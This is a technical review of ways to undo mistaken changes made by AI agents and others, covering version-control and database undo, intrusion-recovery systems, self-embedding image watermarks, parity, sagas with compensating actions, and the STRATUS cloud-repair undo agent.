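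### Tests with Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 scenarios, each with two versions of the test data. Several undo procedures that worked when nobody else had made changes failed when somebody else had.

The documented undo command for a Git commit moves the project's history back by one commit, whoever made it. When another contributor had committed after the agent, the command removed that contributor's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on disk. A guard prevented this by blocking the undo if anyone had committed since the agent.

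Such a guard would not have helped with the lost merge markers, because nobody else had changed anything in that scenario. Only saving the markers beforehand or not committing during the merge would have prevented the loss.

In the SQLite scenario where dropping a table erased a later user's row, a guard against later changes saved the row by leaving the table in place. Even without a later user, dropping a table that numbered its rows automatically left a small difference after the undo, because the internal table SQLite had created to keep count remained, though empty.

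Conditional updates worked better for individual rows. If an agent changes a price from 10 to 12, the reverse command sets it back to 10 only if it is still 12. In the tests, this restored the old value when nobody had made a later edit or when someone had edited a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the command matched no row and left the newer value in place.

### Tracing what a mistake affected

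A merge can keep a colleague's work without showing whether that work was based on the error. If the colleague read a mistaken claim that sales rose 40% and added a paragraph recommending ten new hires, a three-way merge would correct the figure and keep the recommendation.

Researchers have studied this problem in computers that attackers have broken into, where harmful changes also become mixed with legitimate work. Retro, a system from 2010, records which programs read and wrote which files, so that it can follow the effects of a harmful action. Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, describe how it works:

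1. During normal use, Retro saves periodic copies of the files and logs what each program does.
2. After an attack, an administrator identifies the action that started it.
3. Retro restores the files that this action changed and removes the action from the recorded history.
4. It finds the later actions that used those files. If an action's input would now be different, Retro runs it again, then checks whatever that action affected in the same way.

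Retro keeps the repair small by repeating an action only if the inputs it depends on have changed. Suppose an attacker called Eve adds an account to the file that lists a computer's users, and Alice later logs in. Her login reads the same file but depends only on her own entry, which has not changed, so Retro does not need to repeat it. In one test, where an attacker changed the administrator's password, Retro had to repair one process (a running program) and four files. Without the input check, it would have had to repair 430 processes and 274 files.

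Retro repaired the system in all ten of the researchers' scenarios. Six repairs needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. In the scenario closest to an agent's mistaken deletion, an attacker deleted a user's files. Retro restored them and sent the user a note with a corrected version of the file list shown earlier on the screen.

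Retro's logging slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of data a day, depending on the workload. Retro can undo an attack only while the logs from when it happened still exist.

In the hardest scenario, the attacker replaced the program that handles remote logins. Every later login depended on the replacement, and Retro could not repeat those logins because it did not control the users' computers. It had to prompt the administrator to redo each session, which Kim and colleagues admit would be impractical on a real system. An agent that corrupts something everyone uses, such as a company's price list, could cause a similar problem.

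Reconstructing exactly what would have happened without the undone change is not always desirable. In one test, removing Eve's account freed her user number. If Retro had repeated the command that created Alice's account, Alice would have received a different number, and Retro would have had to repeat her whole session. The researchers changed the procedure to keep Alice's original number whenever it was available.

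*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, which applies the same approach to websites that store their data in a database. Warp keeps several versions of each database row and records what users type and click. During a repair, it rolls back the affected rows, repeats the requests whose inputs have changed and replays users' actions on the corrected pages. If an action no longer makes sense, such as an edit to a page the attacker created, Warp asks the user what to do.

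The researchers tested Warp on a wiki with 100 users. It repaired all six scenarios, four of them without any user's help. One began with an honest mistake, as many agent incidents do, when an administrator gave a user permission to edit the wrong pages. Warp withdrew the permission and reversed the edits that depended on it, repeating only 13 of 1,000 page visits. The repair took 11 seconds, compared with 177 seconds of computing time for the original activity. In the two scenarios where every page visit had to run again, the repair took about ten times as long as the original.

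Warp also merges text when it replays edits. In one test, an attack added text to pages that eight people then edited. With merging, Warp removed the added text and reapplied everyone's edits, while without merging, all eight had to resolve a conflict. When the attack had overwritten the pages completely, all eight had conflicts even with merging. Recording this information reduced the number of pages the site could serve by 24% to 27% and took 2 to 3.2 GB a day.

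*Ancora* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that relies less on rerunning programs. It restores a snapshot from before an attack, then replays only the legitimate changes from the logs. In tests of 20 attacks on ten web applications, recovery was 99.9% accurate. The main difficulty was working out which changes belonged to the attacker, because many users' requests reach the database through shared connections. Giving an agent its own database account would make its direct changes much easier to identify.

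Identifying the agent's changes does not show who relied on them. If the agent entered a wrong price and a user typed in a total based on it, the user's entry is a legitimate change, and replaying it would write the same wrong total.

### Decisions based on bad data

Retro and Warp can rerun a program with corrected input, but they cannot determine what a person would have decided. Suppose an agent wrongly sets the stock of chairs to zero, and a manager who sees this orders 200 more. Warp could restore the stock figure and replay the manager's typing on the corrected page. The order form would still accept the same entries, so Warp would place the order again without reporting a conflict. The log could show who had viewed the wrong figure, so someone could ask them whether it influenced their decisions.

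When a language model has made a decision using false information, a system can run it again with corrected information. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, use this to repair the effects of false information in an agent's stored memory. Once a person or another program has identified the faulty memory, their method follows recorded links from that memory to the claims, plans, tool calls and new memories that used it. The method keeps those that also have support from an unaffected source, disables newer memories that repeat the false information and reruns the steps needed to correct the final answer.

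On 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support, the method produced a correct answer in 85.3% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which let a language model choose the repairs. However, when the agent used the repaired memory again, the original failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to rerunning only the steps that the answer needed.

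The check for other support is also lenient. If a travel plan sets both a destination and a budget, one unaffected source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. The method can't reverse effects outside the agent's records, so a booking based on the wrong budget would have to be cancelled separately.

This kind of tracing depends on records that many agents do not keep. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that reversing decisions based on bad information was the rarest capability among the systems it covered. Each time an agent acts, it has to record which information led to the action. Otherwise, people may be able to correct the bad information but will have no reliable list of the decisions that depended on it.

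## Recovery data hidden inside images and other media

Snapshots and journals are stored separately from the content they protect, so someone who has only the content can't use them. Suppose a photographer sends a picture to a client, whose agent paints over a person in the background and saves the result under the same name. The client has no backup, though the photographer may. With embedded recovery data, a program hides the data in the picture's pixels before anyone edits them, so it travels with the picture.

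Researchers call the technique self-embedding when the hidden data describes the picture itself. The idea dates from the late 1990s. Binghamton University's *Publications* lists two papers on it by Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan, from May and October 1999. Most research since then has been about detecting and reversing forgery, so the tests usually involve deliberate tampering, but an agent's mistaken edit damages pixels in the same way.

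### Self-embedding step by step

A colour picture typically stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Each number takes eight bits. The lowest bits matter least to the eye, since changing the last two shifts a colour value by at most 3. Self-embedding replaces these low bits with recovery data:

1. The program divides the picture into blocks, for example of 8 by 8 pixels.
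2. It compresses each block to a digest, a short description from which it can later redraw the block roughly.
3. It hides each digest in the low bits of a distant block, so that one local edit is unlikely to destroy both a block and its digest.
4. It calculates a short check code from each block's contents and hides the code in the same block.
5. To look for damage later, it recalculates every check code and compares it with the hidden one. If they differ, it marks the block as altered.
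6. For each altered block, it finds the distant block that holds the digest and redraws the damaged area.

The first method in Fridrich and Goljan's *Images with self-correcting capabilities* (1999) made its digests with the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform describes a block as a sum of patterns, from smooth shading to fine detail, and the digest stores the rounded strength of each pattern. The rebuilt areas looked about as good as a JPEG saved at 50% quality, but the hidden data was very fragile. The second method hid a shifted copy of the whole picture, reduced to fewer colours, and its results got worse gradually as noise increased.

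The check in step 5 has to cover both the hidden digest and the visible content. In the scheme that *Security analysis of a self-embedding fragile image watermark scheme* (2018) examines, the program feeds both into a hash function, which turns any input into a short code that almost always changes when the input does. The program can then detect a damaged digest as damage to the block that carries it.

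A secret key usually determines where each digest goes. *A recent survey of self-embedding fragile watermarking scheme for image authentication* (Rakhmawati, Wirawan and Suwadi, 2019) gives a simple rule that sends the digest of block X to block (kX mod N) + 1, where k is the key, N is the number of blocks and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With eight blocks and a key of 3, the digests of blocks 1 to 8 go to blocks 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6 and 1. With a key of 2, they go to blocks 3, 5, 7, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 1, so two digests are sent to the same block. To avoid this, the key and the number of blocks must have no common factor other than 1. Someone can also work out a rule this simple from a few sample pictures, so later schemes use a random-looking order.

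### How much a picture can hold

A 512-by-512-pixel image with three 8-bit colour values per pixel takes 6,291,456 bits. Hiding two bits in each value provides 1,572,864 bits for recovery data, a quarter of the total. Each 8-by-8-pixel block contains 1,536 bits and can hold 384 hidden bits. If a check code uses 32 of them, 352 remain for a compressed copy of another block. Few detailed blocks can be compressed that far without loss, so the copy normally allows only an approximate repair.

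Hiding data also changes every protected picture, including those that nobody ever damages. Researchers usually measure the change as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between the original and changed colour values. A higher PSNR means a closer match. At 44 dB, a typical colour value is off by less than 2 out of 255, at 30 dB by about 8, and at 24 dB by about 16.

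If the hidden bits are unrelated to the ones they replace, the expected PSNR follows from the number of low bits used:

| Low bits used per colour value | Space in a 512 by 512 picture | Expected PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786,432 bits | 51.1 dB |
| 2 | 1,572,864 bits | 44.2 dB |
| 3 | 2,359,296 bits | 37.9 dB |

Measurements agree closely. On one test picture, Rakhmawati and colleagues report 44.15 to 44.27 dB for three schemes and 37.15 dB for a fourth, which uses three low bits.

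These schemes overwrite the original low bits even in blocks that nobody edits, so they can't return the exact original file. Reversible data hiding embeds the data so that a program can remove it and restore every bit, but it has less room for recovery data. *From Image to Imuge* (2021) notes that one such scheme worked only when less than 3.2% of the picture had been altered.

### When an edit destroys the digest too

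If an edit alters both a block and the block that holds its digest, the program can't rebuild the first block. Researchers call this the coincidence problem. If the program placed the digests at random and an edit alters 30% of the blocks, each altered block has a 30% chance of losing its digest as well. In a picture with 4,096 blocks, about 1,229 would be altered, and the program couldn't rebuild about 369 of those.

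Hiding a second copy of each digest in an independently chosen block reduces the loss to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9% of the altered blocks (about 111 blocks). *TRLF* (Bolourian Haghighi, Taherinia and Monsefi, 2018) describes earlier schemes that keep two or three copies.

| Share of blocks altered | Altered blocks lost with one copy | With two copies | With three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
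| 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

With two low bits per colour value, keeping two copies would cut each digest from 352 bits to 176, so the program could rebuild more blocks but less accurately.

Placing digests carefully can preserve more of them than placing them entirely at random, because an edit often covers one connected area. *Image Fragile Watermarking Algorithm Based on Deneighborhood Mapping* (2022) describes a scheme that hides digests from the upper half of a picture at random places in the lower half, and vice versa. If an edit is confined to the upper half, all the digests needed to repair it remain intact. If the edit extends into both halves, some blocks lose their digests by chance.

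A more efficient approach is to mix the digests together. An operation called XOR, for example, mixes two digests by writing 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match. Mixing 1011 and 0110 gives 1101, and anyone who has the mixture and one digest can calculate the other. Korus and Dziech (2013), in *Efficient Method for Content Reconstruction With Self-Embedding*, used fountain codes, which produce many such mixtures. A program can recover all the digests from almost any large enough set of surviving mixtures. It uses the check codes to identify which blocks are missing.

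Korus and Dziech tested their method on 10,000 photographs, and the rebuilt content averaged 37 dB in quality even with half of the picture altered. *Decoding coefficients recovery based on modified Gauss-Jordan elimination for tampered content reconstruction* (2026) reports that recovery was still possible with 90% altered. Such a recovery has to be coarse, because in the 512 by 512 example the intact tenth of the picture would hold about 157,000 hidden bits, or 43 for each altered block of 1,536 bits.

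### Why saving as JPEG can destroy the hidden data

JPEG compression makes files smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to notice, and these schemes hide their data in that same detail. *Beyond Detection* (Chen and Lu, 2026) tested an earlier scheme designed for medical images. After JPEG compression at quality 70, only 50.5% of its hidden bits were correct, about the same as random guessing. The check codes also stop matching, so a program that relied on them would mark almost the whole picture as altered.

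An ordinary edit can destroy embedded recovery data. If an agent removes a small blemish from a protected picture and saves the result as a JPEG, it loses the recovery data for the entire picture.

Neural methods try to hide data so that it survives such treatment. Researchers train one network to hide data in a picture and another to extract it after the picture has been damaged. Training rewards the networks for hiding data in ways that survive the damage.

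### ReImage: a shuffled copy of the whole picture

*Robust Image Self-Recovery against Tampering using Watermark Generation with Pixel Shuffling* (Kim and Seo, 2025) describes ReImage, which hides a complete copy of a picture inside the picture itself. ReImage works on images of 256 by 256 pixels.

ReImage first uses a network called the watermark generator to turn the picture into a version that is easier to hide. It then cuts this version into small pieces and rearranges them in a fixed order. A second network combines the shuffled copy with the original picture to produce a protected picture that looks much like the original.

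The second network consists of 12 invertible blocks, which are calculations that a program can run backwards. Each takes two inputs, X₁ and X₂, and produces two outputs:

Y₁ = X₁ + φ(X₂)

Y₂ = X₂ · exp(s(Y₁)) + η(Y₁)

φ, s and η are smaller neural networks. Anyone with both outputs can get the inputs back by calculating X₂ = (Y₂ − η(Y₁)) · exp(−s(Y₁)) and then X₁ = Y₁ − φ(X₂). None of the smaller networks has to run backwards.

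Exact reversal requires both outputs, but ReImage keeps only one, as the protected picture, and discards the other. Another network has to estimate the discarded output during recovery, which is one reason the recovered picture is only an approximation.

After someone edits the picture, ReImage extracts the hidden copy, puts its pieces back in order and reverses the watermark generator. An enhancement network fills in the missing parts using what surrounds them. Another network marks the areas it classifies as altered. ReImage replaces those areas with the recovered version and keeps the rest of the edited picture.

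In this kind of network, an edit to one part of the protected picture damages the same part of the hidden copy, so an unshuffled copy would be missing exactly what the user needs. Moving the whole copy sideways would shift the damage to a different part of the copy, but it would still form one large hole. Shuffling scatters the damage into many small gaps, each with intact material nearby.

Kim and Seo trained the networks on 118,000 photographs. During training, they replaced 10% to 50% of each protected picture with part of another image, using boxes or brush strokes, and added noise, blurring or JPEG compression. They then tested versions of the system on 1,000 pictures in which Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had redrawn an object. All the figures are PSNR in dB, measured against the original:

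| Version | Protected picture | Whole picture after recovery | Edited area after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 35.93 | 25.82 | 16.44 |
| Shuffling only | 25.78 | 22.95 | 18.32 |
| Shuffling and enhancement | 26.19 | 24.25 | 18.91 |
| Full ReImage | 36.10 | 30.57 | 23.93 |

Shuffling alone helped in the edited area but made the protected picture much worse, because the shuffled pieces create many sharp edges and are hard to hide. Only the full version includes the watermark generator, which solved most of this problem by producing a copy that stays smooth after shuffling.

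The score for the edited area best shows how well the method undoes a change, since the whole-picture score includes parts that nobody edited. In the edited area, the method scored 23.93 dB, well above the 20.98 dB of the best earlier method in the comparison, but a typical colour value is still off by 16. Some of the error comes from misjudging which pixels were altered. When Kim and Seo gave the system the true outline of the edit, the score rose to 25.95 dB.

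Results were similar for other edits. The edited area reached 23.96 dB with a newer version of Stable Diffusion, 22.59 dB with material pasted in from elsewhere, and 22.75 dB on 100 pictures edited with Photoshop's generative tools. Enlarging the edit from 10% to 60% of the picture lowered the quality of the edited area by only 0.39 dB.

JPEG compression at quality 60, which is stronger than any compression used in training, reduced the quality of the whole recovered picture from 31.91 dB to 27.10 dB. Cropping and rotation reduced it further, to 23.81 dB and 22.61 dB respectively, even after extra training on such changes.

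### RecoverMark: a face hidden in the background

*RecoverMark* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) protects only the most important part of a picture, in this case a face. It assumes that a forger who changes the face will leave the background looking the same, since obvious changes there would reveal the forgery. This makes the background a good place to hide a copy of the face.

One program separates the face from the background, and an encoder network compresses the face. A hiding network then blends the compressed face into the background. To recover the face, an extraction network reads the hidden data and a decoder turns it back into an image. Comparing the recovered face with the visible one shows where someone has changed the visible face.

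Training has two stages. In the first, the networks learn to change the background as little as possible and to recover the face accurately. They also learn to output a plain white image when a background contains no hidden face, which prevents false recoveries. In the second stage, the encoder and decoder stay fixed while the other two networks are trained on damaged pictures. The damage includes noise over the visible face, so that the extraction network cannot just copy that face.

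The hardest damage to withstand in training is a regeneration attack, in which a generative model redraws the whole picture so that it looks almost the same but no longer contains the hidden data. An and colleagues train against this attack for the first half of the second stage, then add noise, JPEG compression and blurring one at a time. When they introduced the regeneration attack later, the networks did not learn to withstand it.

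The researchers trained the system on a collection of celebrity portraits and tested it on others. An image-editing model changed the faces, and the pictures also went through one of six further treatments. The table compares the recovered faces with those from Imuge+, an earlier neural method that hides a copy of the whole picture:

| Further treatment | RecoverMark | Imuge+ |
|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | 22.2 dB | 7.3 dB |
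| Removal of patches | 16.6 dB | 14.4 dB |
| Noise | 23.3 dB | 10.4 dB |
| JPEG compression | 23.3 dB | 10.8 dB |
| Blurring | 21.7 dB | 11.0 dB |
| Lattice attack (not used in training) | 23.2 dB | 9.1 dB |

Results were similar on a second collection of faces. But Imuge+ scored higher than RecoverMark, 22.7 dB to 17.2 dB, when Stable Diffusion made the edits and the further treatment removed patches of the picture, probably because those patches contained part of the hidden face.

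The method also needs enough background. Quality stayed high when the face filled up to 60% of the picture but fell more clearly above that, so the method is poorly suited to close-up portraits. An and colleagues expect it to work for other objects, but they tested it only on faces.

### A hidden code of about a thousand bits

Chen and Lu hide far less data so that more of it survives. A traditional scheme that hides three bits in each colour value would put 589,824 bits into a 256 by 256 picture, while theirs hides at most 1,024.

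The method starts with a network that describes a picture using a codebook, a fixed list of visual features. For each patch, the network stores only the number of the closest entry in the list. It does this at several scales, beginning with a coarse grid for the whole picture and adding finer grids for detail. If the codebook has 4,096 entries, each number takes 12 bits, and grids of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 patches would need 660 bits in total. Adding a grid of 36 would bring this to 1,092 bits, which is too many, so the system would hide only the first five grids.

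Networks of this kind normally put most of the useful information in the finest grids. Chen and Lu randomly dropped the last few grids during training so that the network had to put more of that information in the early ones.

The method hides the code with EditGuard, an existing system that can also locate edits. A second version hides the code in pictures made by an image generator. During recovery, the system reads the coarse grids, and a transformer (the type of network behind language models) predicts the finer ones. The system uses these predictions in the altered areas and keeps the edited picture's content elsewhere. A decoder then draws the result.

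After JPEG compression at quality 70, 99.2% of the hidden code's bits were correct with EditGuard and 99.5% with the version for generated pictures. The recovered picture is less accurate than the code because the code is only a rough description of the original.

Chen and Lu tested the method on photographs in which Stable Diffusion had redrawn an object. As well as measuring PSNR, they checked whether a search program could use the recovered picture to find the original in a collection:

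| Method | PSNR | Original ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| RePaint, which fills the gap without any hidden data | 18.96 dB | 25.7% |
| Hidden code alone | 24.66 dB | 76.8% |
| Hidden code with the transformer guided by the edit's location | 23.56 dB | 87.4% |

### Original pixels and plausible ones

Adding the transformer made the original easier to find but moved the recovered picture's colour values further from the original's. The transformer adds details that suit the scene, such as feathers on a bird, but places them slightly differently from the original photograph. Chen and Lu acknowledge that their recovered pictures resemble the originals but differ in individual pixels.

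Recovered content can come from three sources. Reversible hiding can return the original pixels. A saved digest of the original gives an approximation. A generative model working only from the surrounding picture produces a guess, which may look better than the approximation. The neural methods combine the last two. They use hidden data where it survives and fill in what is missing, and the finished picture does not show which details came from which source.

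The difference between the original and a convincing replacement matters most for small details that carry meaning. Suppose an agent paints over a medicine label that reads "30 mg". A coarse digest might preserve only a white label with dark marks on it. A network could turn those marks into a crisp "80 mg", and the PSNR would hardly change because the two digits differ in only a few pixels. A convincing replacement may be good enough for a holiday photograph, but in a medical scan or a photograph used as evidence, people should treat a recovered area as a sign of what was there and check any important detail against another source.

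### When a generative editor redraws everything

All these methods need part of the picture to survive. Some image generators produce an entirely new picture when asked for a small edit, even if most of it looks unchanged. Low-bit schemes then fail because none of the old low bits remain.

RecoverMark's results under the regeneration attack show that hidden data can survive when an image is redrawn to closely match the original. At 22.2 dB, the recovered face was only about 1 dB worse than after JPEG compression. But An and colleagues had trained the system on this attack, and the background still looked the same afterwards. The result is little evidence of how well recovery would work after an agent turns a photograph into a watercolour, moves the people or changes the camera angle, because those edits would alter the background that holds the hidden face.

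ReImage keeps the areas it identifies as unaltered. A complete redraw leaves no such areas, so ReImage would have to rely entirely on the extracted copy. Its tests with large edits went up to only 60% of the picture.

An agent can also delete the picture or replace it with a new file, which destroys the hidden data. Keeping an untouched copy of the original is simpler and protects against all of these cases. Embedded data is mainly useful when a picture is shared without that copy.

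### Sound and video

Self-embedding suits uncompressed sound well. A CD-quality recording has two channels, each with 44,100 16-bit samples a second. Hiding two bits in every sample provides 176,400 bits a second, enough for a complete MP3 copy at 128,000 bits a second plus check codes. Listeners would probably not notice, because the two lowest bits make up a much smaller part of a 16-bit sample than of an 8-bit colour value.

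As with pictures, lossy compression would destroy data hidden this way, so converting the recording to MP3 would remove the backup. If an agent deletes ten seconds from an interview, everything after the cut moves ten seconds earlier, and the recovery program must work out the new positions before it can find the digests.

Video nearly always reaches people in a lossy format, which rules out the simplest schemes. An and colleagues define RecoverMark for a picture or a single video frame, but tested it only on still pictures. VideoShield, which Chen and Lu adapt to hide codes in generated pictures, can show where someone has edited the frames of a generated video, but it does not restore them.

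Processing every video frame separately would also take time. On a high-end graphics card, ReImage needs about 46 milliseconds to protect a 256 by 256 pixel image and 166 milliseconds to recover one, so a minute of video at 25 frames a second would take 69 seconds to protect and just over four minutes to recover, at a resolution far below that of ordinary video. Small differences between the repaired frames could also make the restored area flicker.

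### Why parity does not undo an overwrite

Storage systems use a related method called parity to rebuild data after a disk fails. They calculate an extra block from several data blocks and store it on a different disk. The simplest kind uses XOR, which sets each parity bit to 1 if an odd number of the data bits are 1.

Suppose three disks hold the blocks A = 1010, B = 0110 and C = 0011. The parity block P is the XOR of all three, 1111. If the disk with B fails, the system XORs A, C and P to recover 0110. One parity block, the same size as a single data block, can therefore restore any one of the three.

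Now suppose that no disk fails, but an agent overwrites B with 0000. The storage system treats this as an ordinary change and updates the parity to match:

| | A | B | C | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's change | 1010 | 0110 | 0011 | 1111 |
| After the agent's change | 1010 | 0000 | 0011 | 1001 |

If the disk with B fails now, the system rebuilds 0000. The old value can no longer be recovered from the four blocks. Parity protects whatever the system last stored, even if the change was a mistake. Embedded data has the same weakness if a program embeds new recovery data in a picture after a harmful edit, because the new digests describe the damaged version.

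Parity can undo an overwrite only if someone keeps the old parity block. Programs such as PAR2 can create separate recovery files that stay the same when the protected files change. In the example, combining the old parity of 1111 with A and C would still give 0110. But if the agent had overwritten C as well, one old parity block would not be enough to recover both.

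## Compensating actions for cloud systems and outside services

Snapshots, journals and embedded recovery data can restore data only where the operator has write access. When an agent books a flight, it changes a record in the airline's database, which the agent's operator cannot edit. Restoring every file on the agent's machine to its earlier state would leave the booking in place. The airline would not restore its own database from a snapshot either, because that would erase every other booking made since the snapshot.

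Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, use an online bookshop to show the limits of restoring earlier data. While an order exists only in the shop's own computers, the shop can cancel it by restoring its earlier data. Once the shop has booked a courier, that is no longer enough, because the shop can't roll back the courier's system. Even if the shop owned the courier firm, the van might already have left. The shop can still take a compensating action, such as asking the courier to bring the parcel back.

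### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to organise compensating actions. A saga divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which take effect separately, and pairs them with compensating actions C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If every step succeeds, the compensating actions never run. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. The failed step needs no compensation, because each step is meant to take effect completely or not at all.

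An ordinary database transaction needs no compensation because it keeps every change provisional until the end, usually by locking the data so that nobody else can use it. Colombo and Pace explain that this is impractical for long tasks in busy systems. For example, an airline would not lock a seat for an hour while an agent compares hotels. A saga commits each step early, so other people can see and act on the results before the saga reverses them.

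Compensating actions usually run in reverse order because later steps can depend on earlier ones. In Colombo and Pace's example, a bookshop reduces its stock count, then packs the book and charges the customer at the same time. To cancel the order, the shop must unpack the book before adding it back to the stock count. Otherwise, the count will be wrong if the unpacking fails. The refund does not depend on the unpacking, so the two can happen at the same time. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software designers, permits other orders, such as starting with the data where an inconsistency would do the most harm.

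### A booking that fails at the last step

An agent is arranging a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and then Cologne. It books a flight for $800 and a hotel for $450, then finds that the train is sold out. The prices are invented, but the steps and their compensations follow an example in *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025).

| Step | Result | Compensating action | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book the flight | $800 paid | Cancel, for a $100 fee | $700 |
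| 2. Book the hotel | $450 paid | Cancel free of charge | $450 |
| 3. Book the train | Sold out | None needed | None |

The system cancels the hotel first and then the flight. It needs the booking numbers, prices and cancellation terms to do this, so it must save them as each booking succeeds.

The traveller paid $1,250 and gets $1,150 back. Other effects remain besides the $100 loss. The card statement shows two payments and two refunds, and the refunds may take days to arrive. The airline and the hotel still have the traveller's details. Someone else who wanted the seat may have flown with another airline, and the fare may be higher when the traveller books again.

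When one step fails, replacing it is sometimes better than cancelling everything. Microsoft describes a customer who has booked three flights and then can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Offering a different hotel is better than cancelling the flights, and Microsoft recommends leaving the decision to the customer. In the Berlin example, a later train might save the trip.

The order of the steps also affects how much residue a failure leaves. In its guidance on sagas, Microsoft calls the point of no return the pivot. The system can compensate for the steps before the pivot, and it must be able to repeat the steps after it until they succeed. If the flight were non-refundable, the agent should book it last, after the hotel and the train.

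Reserving first and paying later leaves less to compensate for. Restate is a tool that keeps long-running programs going after crashes. Its documentation, *Rollback on Failures*, describes an agent that reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, and confirms them only if all three are available. Each booking tool adds a cancellation to a list before it makes the reservation. If a reservation fails permanently, ordinary program code runs the listed cancellations in reverse order, so the rollback does not depend on the language model. Some cancellations may then have no reservation to cancel, and must handle that without failing.

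As with snapshots, nothing triggers a rollback if the agent books the wrong week and every reservation succeeds. In the usual procedure that Colombo and Pace describe, a saga discards its compensating actions once the whole task has succeeded, so they are no longer available if someone discovers the mistake the next day. Microsoft's example design stores the compensating actions in a database, so a customer can still cancel a completed booking.

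Compensating actions can also fail, for instance if the hotel's booking system is down. Microsoft advises designers to record the compensation's progress, make every step safe to repeat and alert a person if repeated attempts fail. arc42's *saga pattern* describes a refund that succeeds too early, because the charge only appeared to have timed out and goes through after the refund.

Other people's later changes can also make a compensating action harmful. If a colleague has added a second guest to a hotel booking since the agent made it, cancelling the booking would leave both guests without a room. The compensating action has to check for such changes, and how it should handle them depends on the application.

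### SagaLLM

Chang and Geng apply sagas to groups of language-model agents working on one task. Their main concern is that models lose track of what they have already done. If an airline cancels a flight, for example, the agents may forget that a hotel booking depended on it and leave the booking active.

SagaLLM keeps three kinds of records outside the models: the current bookings or plans, the operations so far with instructions for reversing each one, and the dependencies between steps. If a flight booking fails, the system follows the dependencies to find which other bookings it must cancel. Separate agents check each plan against the task's requirements, reading only a short text so that they are less likely to overlook something.

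In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested four language models on four scheduling problems. In one, a driver collects two friends from an airport before a wedding, and an accident at 1:00 triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had the driver setting out for the airport just after 1:00, even though the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 mentioned the accident but kept the normal travel times. SagaLLM is designed to avoid such errors by starting each new plan from the recorded positions of the people involved.

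The evidence for SagaLLM is limited. Chang and Geng describe individual cases and give no success rates, and OpenAI's o1 model produced a workable wedding schedule without SagaLLM. The tests involved only schedules, so they do not show how well SagaLLM would cancel real bookings or recover payments.

### STRATUS and its undo agent

Compensation can come much closer to exact restoration in a cloud system that the operator controls. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs failing cloud services. One agent detects problems, another diagnoses them and a third attempts a repair. An undo agent reverses repairs that make things worse.

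The services run on Kubernetes, a platform that manages programs across many computers. An operator gives Kubernetes a description of the desired state, such as three running copies of a program, and Kubernetes starts or stops copies until the system matches. The operator can reverse many kinds of change just by giving Kubernetes the earlier description.

STRATUS records each action on a stack. Each entry contains the command, the type of resource it affected and that resource's recorded state. To undo a repair, the undo agent removes entries one at a time, newest first, and restores the state in each without changing the rest of the system. The undo agent follows a fixed procedure, but the researchers are exploring a version in which a language model could choose to undo only some of the actions.

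Each attempted repair is a transaction with four steps:

1. The repair agent records the starting state and gets exclusive permission to make changes.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It calculates how severe the system's problems now are.
4. It keeps the changes if the system is still running and the severity is no higher than at the start. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them.

The severity score is a weighted sum:

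severity = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service agreements, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. The score may rise during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so STRATUS keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty program version raises the score from 15 to 30, so STRATUS restores the state that scored 15.

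Chen and colleagues prove that the severity after each completed transaction is never higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a transaction restores the starting state exactly. To meet the second assumption, STRATUS rejects actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Where possible, it also runs commands in a trial mode first to find errors without changing anything.

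The researchers acknowledge that it remains difficult to exactly undo changes to data inside applications and interactions with outside services, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. The guarantee also does not cover what happens during a transaction. While the score stands at 30, customers may be unable to use the service, and undoing the repair cannot reverse that downtime. The score also does not directly measure lost data. If an agent wiped an archive that no running program used, there might be no alert to make STRATUS undo the change.

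The team tested STRATUS on 13 simulated failures, using GPT-4o, and compared it with two reduced versions:

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Retry without undoing the failed attempt | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |

Retrying helped much more when each attempt began from a clean state. The best competing agent repaired 6 of the first 13 failures. On a second set of 18 failures, STRATUS repaired 50%, compared with 9.2% for the competing agent. But in eight of those problems, STRATUS restarted the failed components. This happened to remove the artificial fault and might not fix a real one. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, finds that the evidence for such rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

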